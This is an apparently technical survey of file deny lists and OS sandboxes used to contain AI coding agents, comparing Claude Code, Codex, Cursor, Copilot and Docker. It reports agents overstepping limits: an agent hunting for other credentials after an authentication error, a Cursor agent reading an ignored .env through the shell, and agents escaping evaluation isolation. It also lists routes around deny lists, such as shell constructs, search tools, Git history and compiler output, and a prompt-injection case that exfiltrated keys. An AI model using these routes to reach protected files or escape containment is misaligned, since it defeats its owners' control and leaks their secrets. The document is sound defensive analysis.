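# File deny lists and information-flow control for containing tool-using AI agents

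## What has to be contained, and what are the ways of doing it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, requesting a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command, and receiving the result as text before making its next request. Coding agents do this on a programmer's own machine, with that programmer's privileges. Such machines often hold things the agent should not read, such as passwords, payment keys and source code under a restrictive licence. The common way to stop an agent from reading them is a file deny list, which is a list of patterns. The agent's software refuses any request that matches a pattern and checks all others against its other rules. Most of the patterns are glob patterns, which are paths with wildcards. For example, `**/.env` matches a file named `.env` in any folder. By convention, a `.env` file holds a program's settings and secrets.

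A deny list checks requests, but the owner of a secret cares where its bytes end up, and the same bytes can sit in several files and come back through several tools. Researchers in operating-system security have worked on this problem since the early 1970s and have built other controls for it. To compare those controls with a deny list, we need to be clear about what "contain" means and what kind of agent has to be contained.

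### The agent loop and its tools

The harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls on the machine and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it over the network to the model service. The model replies with a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it locally, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds. The text the model receives in each round is its context.

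Four kinds of tool matter here. A file reader takes a path and returns the file's contents. A search tool takes text and a folder and returns the matching lines from files in that folder. A shell tool takes a command and runs it. An MCP server is a separate program that offers further tools through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application whose clients exchange context with such servers.

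The vendor of the harness writes the file reader and the search tool, so harness code can inspect a path before it opens anything. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that the harness does not implement the programs a shell command starts, so its policies on built-in tools do not apply to them. The harness can inspect only the command's text and its output. In their example, a user approves a routine build command for a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script then reads the user's SSH key (a login credential for other machines) and alters the shell configuration, although neither file appears in the command.

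Anthropic documents the same limit for its own harness, Claude Code. Its rules against reading a path cover the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises in a shell line. Anthropic says they do not cover a command that reads files without naming them, or a script that opens files itself. The University of Vermont's help page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes two paths to the same files, where a control on one "does not automatically cover the other". MCP servers are another path. Codex puts an operating-system boundary around its shell tool only, and Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

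Suppose a web-shop project keeps its payment key in `.env`, and `**/.env` is on the deny list. The agent has a file reader, a search tool, a shell and an MCP server with access to the project folder. It can also reach a few network hosts, including the registry it installs packages from. The owner asks it to fix a failing checkout test, so the agent runs the test through the shell. The test program loads `.env` because it needs the key to connect to the payment company. The payment call fails, and the test framework writes the failed request, including the key, to `logs/test.log`. The agent opens the log to find out what went wrong, as a competent programmer would. The key is now in the agent's context, although no tool call named `.env`. The log is a derived file, meaning a file that holds data copied or computed from another file.

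### Two aims

Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the owner wanted.

One aim is to keep the protected bytes out of the model's context. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes this aim for a physics solver with proprietary modules. The compiler has to open those modules to build the solver, but their bytes must not reach the agent's context or transcript through any channel the harness drives, whether that is a file tool, a process descended from the shell, a script the harness runs for the agent, or a server. Roy makes an exception for ordinary compiler errors, which may quote the line that triggered them because the agent cannot repair the code without it. The web shop has the same structure, with the test program in the compiler's place.

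The other aim is to let the agent read the key but prevent the key from reaching anyone who has no right to it. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who receives a client's income figures and must not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In the web shop's case, the payment company may receive the key but the package registry may not.

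Either aim can fail while the other holds. If a malicious package in the test run reads `.env` and sends the key to a stranger, the second aim fails, but the first holds because the key never reaches the model. If the agent reads the key in the log, fixes the test and sends the key nowhere else, the first aim has failed, though the second may still hold.

Claude Code runs on the user's machine but sends prompts and model outputs over the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains. A tool result is part of the next prompt, so it also reaches the company that runs the model. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days. It keeps consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they let Anthropic use it to improve its models. Some organisations had an arrangement under which Anthropic retained nothing. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in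 force since 9 June 2026, it keeps the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days for those organisations too. Staff can read them only through a controlled and logged procedure, for instance after an automated system flags possible harm.

All that is still a disclosure to another company. Some owners may find it acceptable, but others are not free to make it. Part of the code Roy describes, for example, is under licences that forbid passing on the algorithms. Codex also sends the earlier conversation with every request, so a key that enters the context at the tenth call is disclosed again with each later request until the harness condenses the conversation. Claude Code stores session transcripts on the local disk as plain text, for 30 days by default. A transcript that contains the key is another derived file, and the pattern `**/.env` does not match its name.

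So with a hosted model, an owner who does not count the model provider as an authorised reader can achieve the second aim only by also achieving the first. If the owner runs the model on their own hardware, the second aim no longer requires the first.

### The confinement problem and complete mediation

Lampson (1973) described the second aim in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which imagines a customer who hands data to someone else's program, called a service. Existing protection could stop the service from touching the customer's other data, but not from passing on the data it legitimately had, and the customer would generally see no sign of such a leak. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem. A solution has to let an arbitrary program run while ensuring that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller".

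Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage is anything the service can write and an unconfined program can later read, such as a temporary file. A legitimate channel is an output the service is supposed to have; his example is the bill, in which a service could encode a few bits of the customer's data. A covert channel is something not intended for communication, such as the load the service puts on the machine, which another program can measure. In the web shop, `logs/test.log` is storage, a request to the package registry is a legitimate channel, and the timing of those requests could be a covert channel.

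The simplest rule that guarantees confinement forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson rejected it as impractical, and an agent under that rule could not run the test. Under his workable alternative, transitivity, if a confined program calls another that the customer does not trust, the second program "must also be confined". An agent's boundary must therefore extend beyond the shell to every process the shell starts and every MCP server the harness connects to, unless the owner has reason to trust a particular one.

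The comparison fails in one respect, because Lampson wanted to stop data from reaching the service's owner. A hosted model works by receiving data on its owner's servers, and no boundary on the user's machine can take back bytes that the harness has already sent. A control meant to keep data from the model provider therefore has to act before the data enters the context.

Complete mediation is the principle for that earlier point. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the principle to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component and puts a reference monitor between the model and everything it can affect. The monitor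 checks each request against a policy, and no request may bypass it.

Harnesses with deny lists fall short because they have several checks, each covering only some of the tools, and some reads go through none of them. Roy found such unchecked routes in a working deployment and describes them as a failure of complete mediation. It is also hard to identify the source of a read, because the build runs under the agent's user account, as a child of the agent's shell. At the file itself, the compiler's read and the agent's read look the same. They differ in why the file is opened and where the bytes go next.

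The web shop remains exposed even if a monitor checks every file access. `logs/test.log` is a different object from `.env`, so if the owner has set no rule on the log, the monitor will correctly let the agent read it.

### Agents that err, agents that attackers mislead, and hostile agents

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own. Overeagerness and honest mistakes can both count as error here, which leaves three cases.

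An agent can do harm by mistake while trying to complete its task. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Most of the trouble people report seems to come from error. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and attributed 130 of them at least partly to wrong actions by the model and 56 to instructions that the model ignored or lost. Prompt injection was involved in 21. The categories overlap, and people report what they notice, which is more likely to be a deleted folder than a copied key. Among the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 17% concerned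 leaked secrets, and most of the rest concerned overwritten or deleted files, which a rule about reading does not prevent.

Prompt injection is text in a file, email or web page that the model treats as an instruction. The agent is still trying to serve its user, but an attacker chooses the goal and often where the data goes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read keys from a `.env` file and send them out through a network command that the harness allowed without approval.

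A hostile agent tries to defeat the control. Anthropic wrote in the March post that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whatever the agents' motive, a control in such a case has to hold against an agent that looks for ways around it.

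How useful a control is depends on what it has to contain. A rule on `.env` helps with an agent that would otherwise open the file while exploring the project, but an attacker who injects text can direct the agent to the log instead. A hostile agent could disguise the key before sending it, so that a filter looking for the key would miss it. Lampson's covert channels become a practical worry only with such an agent. He thought that closing them fully might cost too much, and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage limit how much data the channels can carry.

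Saltzer and Schroeder refused to count features "usable only for mistake prevention" as protection, though they granted that such features can make any remaining breach likely to be deliberate. Even that is doubtful with agents, because an agent trying to finish its task may treat a refusal as an obstacle and work around it without malice, whereas a person blocked after a mistake usually stops. Zhong and colleagues class 77 of their reports as shell loopholes, in which a policy on the built-in tools did not cover the shell. In several of them, an agent that could not read a file with the file reader read it through the shell. Roy does not treat the model as hostile but still concludes that the boundary cannot depend on its cooperation.

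### The controls

Written instructions therefore can't replace enforcement. In Claude Code, they shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. Five controls enforce limits.

- **Deny list:** the harness compares the path or command text in a tool call with a list of patterns and refuses a match.
- **Sandbox:** the operating system enforces a boundary around a process and its children, so that in Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, file restrictions bind every program a shell command starts, and network traffic goes through a proxy outside the boundary.
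- **Capability system:** a program can use only those objects for which it holds a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves a right of access.
- **Taint tracking:** the system marks data at its source and passes the mark to whatever programs make from it, so that a mark on `.env` would reappear on `logs/test.log`.
- **Information-flow control:** the system attaches labels for secrecy or trustworthiness to data and processes, and checks wherever data moves whether data with that label may go there.

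## How does a file deny list work, and which reads does it miss?

Claude Code's permission rules are a useful example of a deny list because Anthropic documents them in detail. Anthropic changes them often, and the details below date from late November 2026.

### One decision, step by step

A rule is a tool's name followed by a pattern in parentheses. The owner of the web shop would add `Read(**/.env)` to the deny list in a settings file. Suppose the owner starts Claude Code in the project folder, `/home/ana/shop`, and the agent tries to read `/home/ana/shop/api/.env` with the file reader.

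A pattern can match only files below its starting folder, or anchor. Claude Code borrows its pattern syntax from gitignore files, which list the files that the version-control program Git should leave out of a project's history. The harness determines the anchor from the pattern's first characters.

| Pattern begins with | Anchor | Example of a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| `//` | the root of the filesystem | `Read(//**/.env)` blocks every `.env` file on the machine |
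| `~/` | the user's home folder | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` blocks the folder with the user's SSH keys |
| `/` | a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule | `Read(/secrets/**)` in the user's own settings blocks `~/.claude/secrets` |
| `./` or no prefix | the current folder | `Read(.env)` blocks `.env` files in the current folder and below |

The single slash is easy to get wrong. Someone who writes `/Users/alice/file` probably means an absolute path, but Claude Code treats it as a path below the anchor, so the real file stays readable. A rule on `/secrets/**` in the user's settings protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory and leaves the project's `secrets` folder open. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still described slash patterns as relative to the project's root, so rules written then are worth checking.

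The harness then compares the rest of the path with the pattern. A single `*` stands for any text within one file or folder name, and `**` stands for any number of folders, so `**/.env` matches `api/.env`. A bare file name matches at any depth, so `Read(.env)` matches the same files. Neither pattern matches `.env.production`, because the whole name must match. They also don't match a `.env` file in `/home/ana` or in another project, because those files are outside the anchor.

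Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which make it ask the user, and then allow rules. The first match decides, however specific the other rules are. An allow rule for everything in `api` would not make `api/.env` readable, because the harness finds the deny rule first and refuses. If no deny or ask rule had matched, the file reader would have opened the file without a prompt, because by default Claude Code may read the folder it started in. According to Anthropic, the same order applies across settings files, so a deny rule in the user's, the project's or the organisation's settings blocks the call whatever the other files allow.

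To exempt a harmless file, the owner has to use a pattern that starts with `!`. If `Read(!sample.env)` comes after `Read(*.env)`, Claude Code refuses files such as `prod.env` but can still read `sample.env`. In the opposite order, the exemption does nothing. An exemption also cannot cancel a rule from another settings file or reopen a file inside a folder that a rule blocks as a whole. Anthropic documents one way to override a deny rule. A mod, which is an extension the user installs, can approve a call that the rule refuses, unless the organisation manages the machine's settings or the user has logged in with a Team or Enterprise account.

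A harness also has to check where symbolic links lead. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another path. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a link inside a permitted project folder that leads to a payroll folder outside it. Claude Code checks both the requested path and the path it resolves to. A deny rule applies if either path matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. If `api/settings` in the web shop is a link to `.env`, the rule on `.env` blocks the read. If Claude Code cannot work out where a link leads, it refuses the read. When it opens an approved file, it also confirms that the path still leads to the same place, in case something has changed the link since the check.

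This is about as careful as a check on names can be, and some products do less. According to GitHub's documentation of August 2026, the content exclusions for its Copilot assistant did not apply to symbolic links. Even a careful check can follow a link only because the filesystem records where the link points. The filesystem keeps no such record for a copy, so nothing on the disk connects `logs/test.log` with `.env`.

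### What vendors leave outside their lists

Claude Code applies its `Read` rules to some shell commands as well as to its file reader, and the coverage is growing. In May 2026, Anthropic gave four examples of shell commands whose file arguments the harness checks. By November it had added a fifth example, and since version 2.1.257 the harness has also checked any file redirected into a shell command. The rules still do not cover a program that opens files itself, such as the web shop's checkout test.

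Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps its deny list in a file called `.cursorignore`. In September 2026, Cursor's *Ignore files* said that the agent could not open files on the list, but that terminal commands and MCP tools ran outside the editor's file controls and might still read those files. Cursor had given the same answer in January to a user's complaint in the forum thread *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions*. The user reported that the agent found `.env` on the ignore list, proposed shell commands to read it anyway, and said it was using them because the file was ignored. Cursor called this a "known limitation" and advised the user to approve every terminal command by hand, which protects the file only if the user notices what each command would read.

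In August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* warned that neither the Copilot command-line tool nor agent mode in code editors supported content exclusion. On 2 September, GitHub announced in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) that the command-line tool and the Copilot app now supported it. Roy, whose article cites the documentation as of 11 October, still quotes the August warning, although the part about the command-line tool was already out of date. The announcement does not mention agent mode in editors. In it, GitHub promises that Copilot will not use excluded files "as context", but does not specify what happens when a program that the agent starts opens one.

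Docker's agent reads its patterns from a file called `.agentsignore`. According to Docker's *Ignoring files*, as of late November 2026, the agent's file tools refuse to read or write a listed file and omit it from folder listings and search results. Docker warns that the list is not a sandbox. The shell can still print a listed file, because the file tools don't inspect what a shell command does, and any other tool that accesses the disk directly can read it too. Docker also derives permission rules from the list automatically. The file tools resolve a path before checking it, but these rules compare the path as the model wrote it, so a different spelling of the same path can get past them.

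A deny list may therefore change meaning when its owner moves it between these products. GitHub uses a different pattern notation, called fnmatch, and ignores capitalization. Docker told users in August that its patterns behaved exactly like Git's, but by November it had withdrawn that claim and named the library that interprets them. The effect of a match also varies. Junie, JetBrains' coding agent, asks the user for approval before opening a listed file, according to JetBrains' *aiignore*, while the other products refuse to open it. Docker's agent also consults the project's `.gitignore` file, but only to filter its listings and searches, and its file reader will still open the files listed there.

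GitHub notes that a changed exclusion can take up to 30 minutes to reach an editor that is already running. Until then, the editor uses the old list.

### Search tools and indexes

A request to read a file contains the file's path, so the harness can compare it with the patterns before the tool runs. A search request contains some text and a folder, and the tool returns matching lines from files whose paths aren't in the request. If the agent in the web shop searches the project for the payment company's name, the results may well include the line of `.env` that holds the key. Checking the request wouldn't prevent this, because the only path in it is the project folder, which the agent is allowed to read. To protect the file, the search tool has to skip it or remove its lines from the results.

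Docker's search tool skips listed files. Claude Code makes what Anthropic calls a "best-effort attempt" to apply `Read` deny rules to its built-in search tools. An owner who wants to deny searches of the `docs` folder with Grep, Claude Code's text-search tool, has to write `Read(docs/**)`. Claude Code also accepts `Grep(docs/**)` but never applies it to a search, so an owner can easily write a rule that doesn't work. An ask rule on `docs` prompts the user when the agent searches that folder, but not when it searches a folder that contains `docs` and the results include files from it.

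For a time, Cursor's search tool did not apply the deny list. In February 2026, a user running version 2.4.31 put the SSH folder on an ignore list and tried to read a file in it three ways. According to the report, *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, the file reader was blocked, the built-in search tool returned the lines, and a search through the shell worked only some of the time. Cursor confirmed the gap in its search tool. It added that the sandbox did enforce the list in the shell, though inconsistently, and that its documentation, which described less protection there, was out of date. An owner could have discovered the actual coverage only by testing with a harmless file.

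Claude Code treats common shell commands for searching text as read-only and normally runs them without asking the user. Its `Read` rules do not apply when such a search covers a whole folder without naming the protected file. A routine search of the project can therefore bring the payment key into the agent's context without a refusal or prompt, even though the owner's rule is correct and the agent is not trying to get around it.

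Some tools search an index, which the software builds from the files in advance so that searches run quickly. An index is therefore a derived file in the sense used here, and a deny rule on the original does not change an index that already exists. In an older reply to the forum thread *cursorignore not being used*, Cursor explained that its editor applied changes to the ignore list when it next rebuilt the index, about every ten minutes or on a restart. Until then, a search could draw on a file that the owner had just excluded.

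An agent can also read a file that is missing from the index. In *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, a user asked why Cursor's agent could read `.env`. The reply was that `.gitignore` and Cursor's default ignore list, which includes `.env` files, applied only to indexing, and that blocking the agent required an entry in `.cursorignore`. Cursor's help pages have not been clear about this. In May 2026, Cursor wrote that its indexing skipped files Git ignores, and by September it had changed this to a broader statement that such files stayed out of "AI context".

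Language servers also index a project's code, giving the editor information such as where a function is defined or what type of value it returns. GitHub warns that Copilot may receive this information about an excluded file from the editor, along with details of the build configuration. Docker says that `.agentsignore` does not govern its language-server tool. This hardly matters for a file of passwords, because type information seldom contains the passwords themselves, but it matters more for source code under a restrictive licence, where function names and structure can reveal part of what the owner wants to protect.

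### Fifteen routes to one protected file

Roy's study is the most systematic account of what such rules miss in one real deployment. Roy runs Claude Code on the physics solver whose proprietary modules the compiler may read but the agent may not. Four mechanisms were meant to keep the agent from reading those files: a container (an isolated environment with its own view of the disk), Claude Code's permission rules, its sandbox, and a plain-language instruction file. Roy writes as an ordinary user, who cannot change the harness or add security rules to the operating system's kernel.

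Roy listed fifteen ways the protected bytes could reach the agent's context and judged which mechanisms, if any, would refuse each one. The container would refuse none, because the protected files had to be inside the project folder it made available. The instruction file contained the whole rule but did not enforce it. Both the permission rules and the sandbox would refuse two of the routes, the sandbox alone would refuse seven, the permission rules alone would refuse one, and neither would refuse the remaining five. The routes fall into six classes.

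| Class of route | Routes | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed command names the file directly | 2 | refuse | refuses |
| The read is inside a shell construct or a short program | 4 | miss | refuses |
| The file or the reading program goes by another name | 3 | miss | refuses |
| The harness's own file reader opens the file | 1 | refuse | misses |
| A program that the rules permit prints the file | 3 | miss | misses |
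| A helper process outside the sandbox reads the file | 2 | miss | misses |

The seven routes in the second and third rows get past the permission rules because those rules compare text. The command may contain no listed program name or may refer to the file by a path the rule doesn't mention. The sandbox checks the file being opened, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. It misses reads by the harness's own file reader because it applies only to the shell and the programs the shell starts.

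Permitted programs cause more trouble because they can read protected files for the agent. Roy regards the compiler as the most important case. It must be able to open the protected modules, but most compilers can also print a preprocessed source file instead of compiling it, and a rule that lets the compiler run allows both uses. Build recipes, the short scripts that tell the build tool what to do, create a similar problem. If the agent can edit one, an approved build command will run whatever the agent has put there. The version-control tool keeps earlier versions of every file it tracks, and it can print a protected file from that store using a reference that no path rule covers. The web shop has this problem if anyone ever committed `.env` by mistake, since deleting the file later leaves the old version in the history. Claude Code normally runs read-only Git commands without asking for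 approval.

The helper processes are MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at fixed points in its loop). Both run under the agent's user account, and Anthropic's documentation does not describe either as running inside the sandbox.

Roy acknowledges that little of this rests on tests. The table has 60 cells, one for each pairing of a route with a mechanism. Roy read four of them off the rule set, took five from the vendor's own statements, and inferred another 21 from those statements and from how shells behave. The other 30 are the columns for the container and the instruction file, where every answer is the same. Roy saw only two routes refused in practice, both in July 2026 on a decoy folder, and did not run the other thirteen. If a test read of the real files had succeeded, it would have disclosed them, and if it had failed, it would have told Roy about only one wording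 of one command, not the whole class. No second person checked the judgements. The table is best read as a summary of what each mechanism can recognise, and it does not measure how often an agent would get through.

Parts of the map are also out of date. Two of the four routes in the second row depend on redirected input, which Claude Code now checks against its file rules. If that check works as Anthropic describes, the permission rules should refuse these two routes. Both mechanisms would then cover four routes, the sandbox alone would cover five, and the other two counts would not change. Roy expected such changes and placed more weight on some general findings. Matching the text of a command does not control which files the command opens. A rule that names a path cannot specify which program may read it. And if a program inherits its permission from the program that started it, the system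 cannot distinguish a build from the agent that launched it.

The list of fifteen routes is also incomplete, with no row for the harness's search tools or for an index. Every route except the version-control store ends with a program opening the protected file itself, so the study does not cover derived files such as the web shop's log.

Roy sees the practical gaps as part of an older problem that security researchers call purpose-based access control, in which a system permits an access according to its purpose. Roy draws on 2008 work by Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li on how a database could learn the purpose of a request. It could ask the requester, which requires complete trust in the answer. It could assign each application a fixed purpose, which fails for applications that do several things. Or it could infer the purpose, which Byun and Li thought hard to do accurately. An instruction file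 amounts to asking the agent. Exempting the compiler assigns it a fixed purpose, and this has the weakness Byun and Li described because the compiler can also print source code.

Roy then works out what a check must do to enforce the rule. It would have to act when a program opens the file, since a command names only a program. The permission must not pass to other programs that the permitted reader starts, because they could use it for their own purposes. The agent must also not be able to get the permission simply by starting the compiler, and Roy found no existing system that meets this condition. Finally, the check would have to limit what the compiler hands back. Roy accepts ordinary error messages, and also accepts that the finished program contains numerical constants from the protected modules. A rule about who may open a file cannot express this last requirement, because it concerns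 the compiler's output.

### Does a longer list help?

When a list misses a command, the natural response is to add that command. Roy did this for five weeks during ordinary work. Each rule named one command and one path, so the list grew quickly even though it protected the same two paths throughout.

| Version of the list | Rules | Different command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 10 | |
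| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The last column shows that Roy was running out of commands to add. That doesn't mean the list was nearly finished, because adding a program catches only reads in which its name appears in the command next to the protected path. The list still misses reads made through a build recipe or a hook, and it can't ban the compiler without stopping the build.

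The 30 rules in the fourth revision fixed an oversight. The deny list had blocked fifteen commands for the protected folder but not for the single protected file, because the script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each target. With more than 500 rules, it is not surprising that nobody had noticed. Roy had no way in that format to require the same protection for both targets. Roy has since generated all the rules from one inventory of protected files, which prevents that particular mistake.

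Anthropic warns that a deny rule on a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Roy's experience is not unusual. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a study of 1,709 command deny lists from GitHub, which found 69.0% to 98.6% of them incomplete, depending on the type of gap. Deny lists have these gaps because they permit any command their author forgot to forbid. A system that lists what each program may do, such as the type enforcement available in Linux, refuses everything else.

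Long lists also block harmless work. In seven weeks of session records, from June to the end of July 2026, Roy found 64 refused shell calls. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the harness refused the whole line because one command had triggered a rule. In a typical case, the agent tried to delete an old build folder, configure the project and compile it, and a rule against deletion stopped all three steps.

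Those figures are better evidence about command rules in general than about protecting secrets. Roy attributed 28 of the 64 refusals to rules that confined the agent to certain places and 26 to rules against destructive commands. Five were deliberate tests of a boundary, four involved a protected file, and one fitted no category. None blocked ordinary work on the protected files, though the result would probably differ in a project whose protected files change every day. Roy counted only refused shell commands, not refusals by the file reader, and because of how the refusals were sorted, four is the minimum number that involved a protected file.

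### The case for keeping a list

A short list takes little work to set up and check. Docker users add one text file to the project and configure nothing else. Claude Code users can keep the rules under version control so that everyone on a team gets them, and an organisation can set rules that its members cannot remove. Only the organisation-wide rules need an administrator, and none of this requires changes to the build. A colleague can check ten lines of file patterns in a minute to see whether `.env` and the folder of SSH keys are there. Roy's 586 rules were too many to check that quickly, which is a reason to list the files that need protection and keep the list of dangerous commands short.

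A short list is also suited to preventing honest mistakes, the most common kind of trouble, because it stops an exploring agent from opening `.env` and so keeps the key out of the context. If the product also hides listed files from its folder listings and search results, the agent may never learn that they exist. Docker describes its list as a "strong default" that keeps sensitive files out of view and doesn't present it as a boundary against an agent that is trying to reach them, which seems right. It is uncertain how many accidental reads such lists prevent, and Roy's four refusals are too few to support an estimate.

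An owner who uses a sandbox still needs the deny list. In Roy's table, only the permission rules stop the harness's own file reader, and the University of Vermont, in guidance updated on 31 August 2026, also tells its staff that the sandbox's read restrictions do not govern that tool. When the owner switches the sandbox on, Claude Code adds the paths in its `Read` deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so the operating system refuses `.env` to every program that runs inside the sandbox, including the checkout test that needs the key.

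## What changes when the operating system enforces the path rule?

With the sandbox on, the harness no longer has to work out from a command's text which files the command will open. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file and applies the rule while the program runs. The boundary therefore holds, as Anthropic puts it, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". But the rule still identifies files by path, so some of the deny list's problems remain.

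### How the kernel refuses a read

A program cannot read a file from disk by itself. It has to call the kernel to open the path, and if the kernel allows this, the call returns a handle that the program can use to read the file.

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with an altered view of the disk. It relies on mount namespaces. A mount namespace is the kernel's record of which storage appears at which path, and two processes in different namespaces can open the same path and get different files. In the web shop, the read of `.env` goes like this:

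1. The agent asks for a shell command that runs the checkout test. The harness collects the denied paths and passes them to bubblewrap with the command.
2. Bubblewrap asks the kernel for a new mount namespace. In Codex's case, according to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, it first makes the entire real filesystem visible there as read-only. It then makes the project folder writable and mounts a cover over each denied file.
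3. Bubblewrap starts the shell in this namespace, and the shell starts the test program.
4. The test program asks the kernel to open `/home/ana/shop/.env`.
5. The kernel follows the path through the namespace and arrives at the cover. In Cursor's sandbox, according to the forum thread *Documentation feedback*, the cover has no permissions at all, so the kernel returns an error and the program gets no bytes.

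Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, restricts a process without changing its view of the disk. The harness gives the process a profile that lists the operations and paths it may use. When the test program tries to open `.env`, the kernel finds the real file, checks the profile and returns the error "Operation not permitted".

Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a program restrict itself before it starts another one. The program gives the kernel a list of folders and the rights to keep beneath each. Whenever a restricted program tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether any folder containing that file grants the right. Landlock rules can only grant access, so a program can't use them to open the project folder but block one `.env` inside it. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap doesn't fully work. OpenAI's *Permissions* notes that Codex refuses to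 run a command if the available mechanism can't enforce a policy that mixes access in this way.

Child processes inherit all three limits because the kernel stores them with the process rather than the program it runs. When a process starts a child, the kernel copies the limits to the child, which keeps them even if it loads a different program. Otherwise, a restricted shell could escape by starting an unrestricted one. The limits therefore still apply when a test framework four programs removed from the agent's command tries to open `.env`.

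The sandbox does not confine a service that was already running, and a sandboxed program may be able to get that service to act on its behalf. Docker's background service is the standard example. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands contact it effectively gives them access to the whole machine. Under Lampson's transitivity condition, the service would have to be confined too. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the equivalent messages between applications by default. On Linux, it needs an optional system-call filter to block connections to such local services.

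### What agent sandboxes allow by default

By default, the main products protect against damage much better than they protect secrets. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI (including *Agent approvals & security*) and Cursor (*sandbox.json reference*) as it stood in October and November 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The whole computer, apart from denied paths | The rest of the disk as well as the project, unless a profile denies it | The whole filesystem, apart from ignored files |
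| Writes | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | No host until someone approves it | Off | Off |
| Read-only inside the project | Agent settings, shell start-up files, Git hooks and others | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` | Most agent and editor settings, Git hooks, `.cursorignore` |

Anthropic states that Claude Code's default "still allows reading credential files" and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. Turning on the sandbox without writing any rules therefore does not protect `.env`. Under Cursor's default setting, the user's SSH key folder is always readable.

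The last row matters because a sandboxed command that could edit the agent's settings could add a hook, which the harness would later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives a similar warning about build steps and start-up files, which another tool or user may later run without the original limits.

OpenAI explains that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. The sandboxes also fail differently. If Claude Code's can't start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, the harness runs commands without a sandbox by default, though the owner can make it stop instead. On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox, but Codex has one whose stronger form runs commands as a separate user with fewer privileges.

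### When an allowed path and a denied path overlap

If the owner blocks reads of the whole home folder, allows reads of the project folder inside it, and blocks every `.env` file, the project's `.env` matches all three rules.

In Claude Code, the rule for the narrower path currently takes precedence. Anthropic's *settings reference*, in a copy from November, states that an exact or wildcard denial stays in force inside a broader allowed folder. The project is readable because it is narrower than the home folder, and `.env` is blocked because it is narrower than the project. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gave a conflicting answer earlier, in May 2026, when it said that allowed reads take precedence over denied ones, which would make `.env` readable. The University of Vermont still gives that answer.

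*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the same rule with almost the same example. Soldani checked the rule against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November but did not test the software separately. The older answer describes how the software behaved on macOS before version 2.1.236, when a broader allowed folder reopened files that a wildcard had denied. Old installations may still have this weaker behaviour.

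OpenAI applies the same rule in Codex, and if two entries name the same path, a denial overrides permission to write, which overrides permission to read. Snowflake's coding agent uses the same setting names as Claude Code, but *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* says that the list of denied reads takes precedence. Blocking the home folder there would presumably also block the project inside it, even if the owner had allowed access to the project. Copying a configuration from one product to another can therefore expose a secret or prevent the agent from doing its work.

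Systems also differ in how they handle wildcards. Seatbelt can compare a pattern with each path as a program opens it. A mount has to cover a particular file, so on Linux the harness must search for matches beforehand. Codex lists the files that match a denied pattern before the sandbox starts, and the owner can limit how many folders deep it searches. With a limit of three, the list would omit a `.env` five folders down. It would also omit any `.env` that the command creates while running, regardless of depth.

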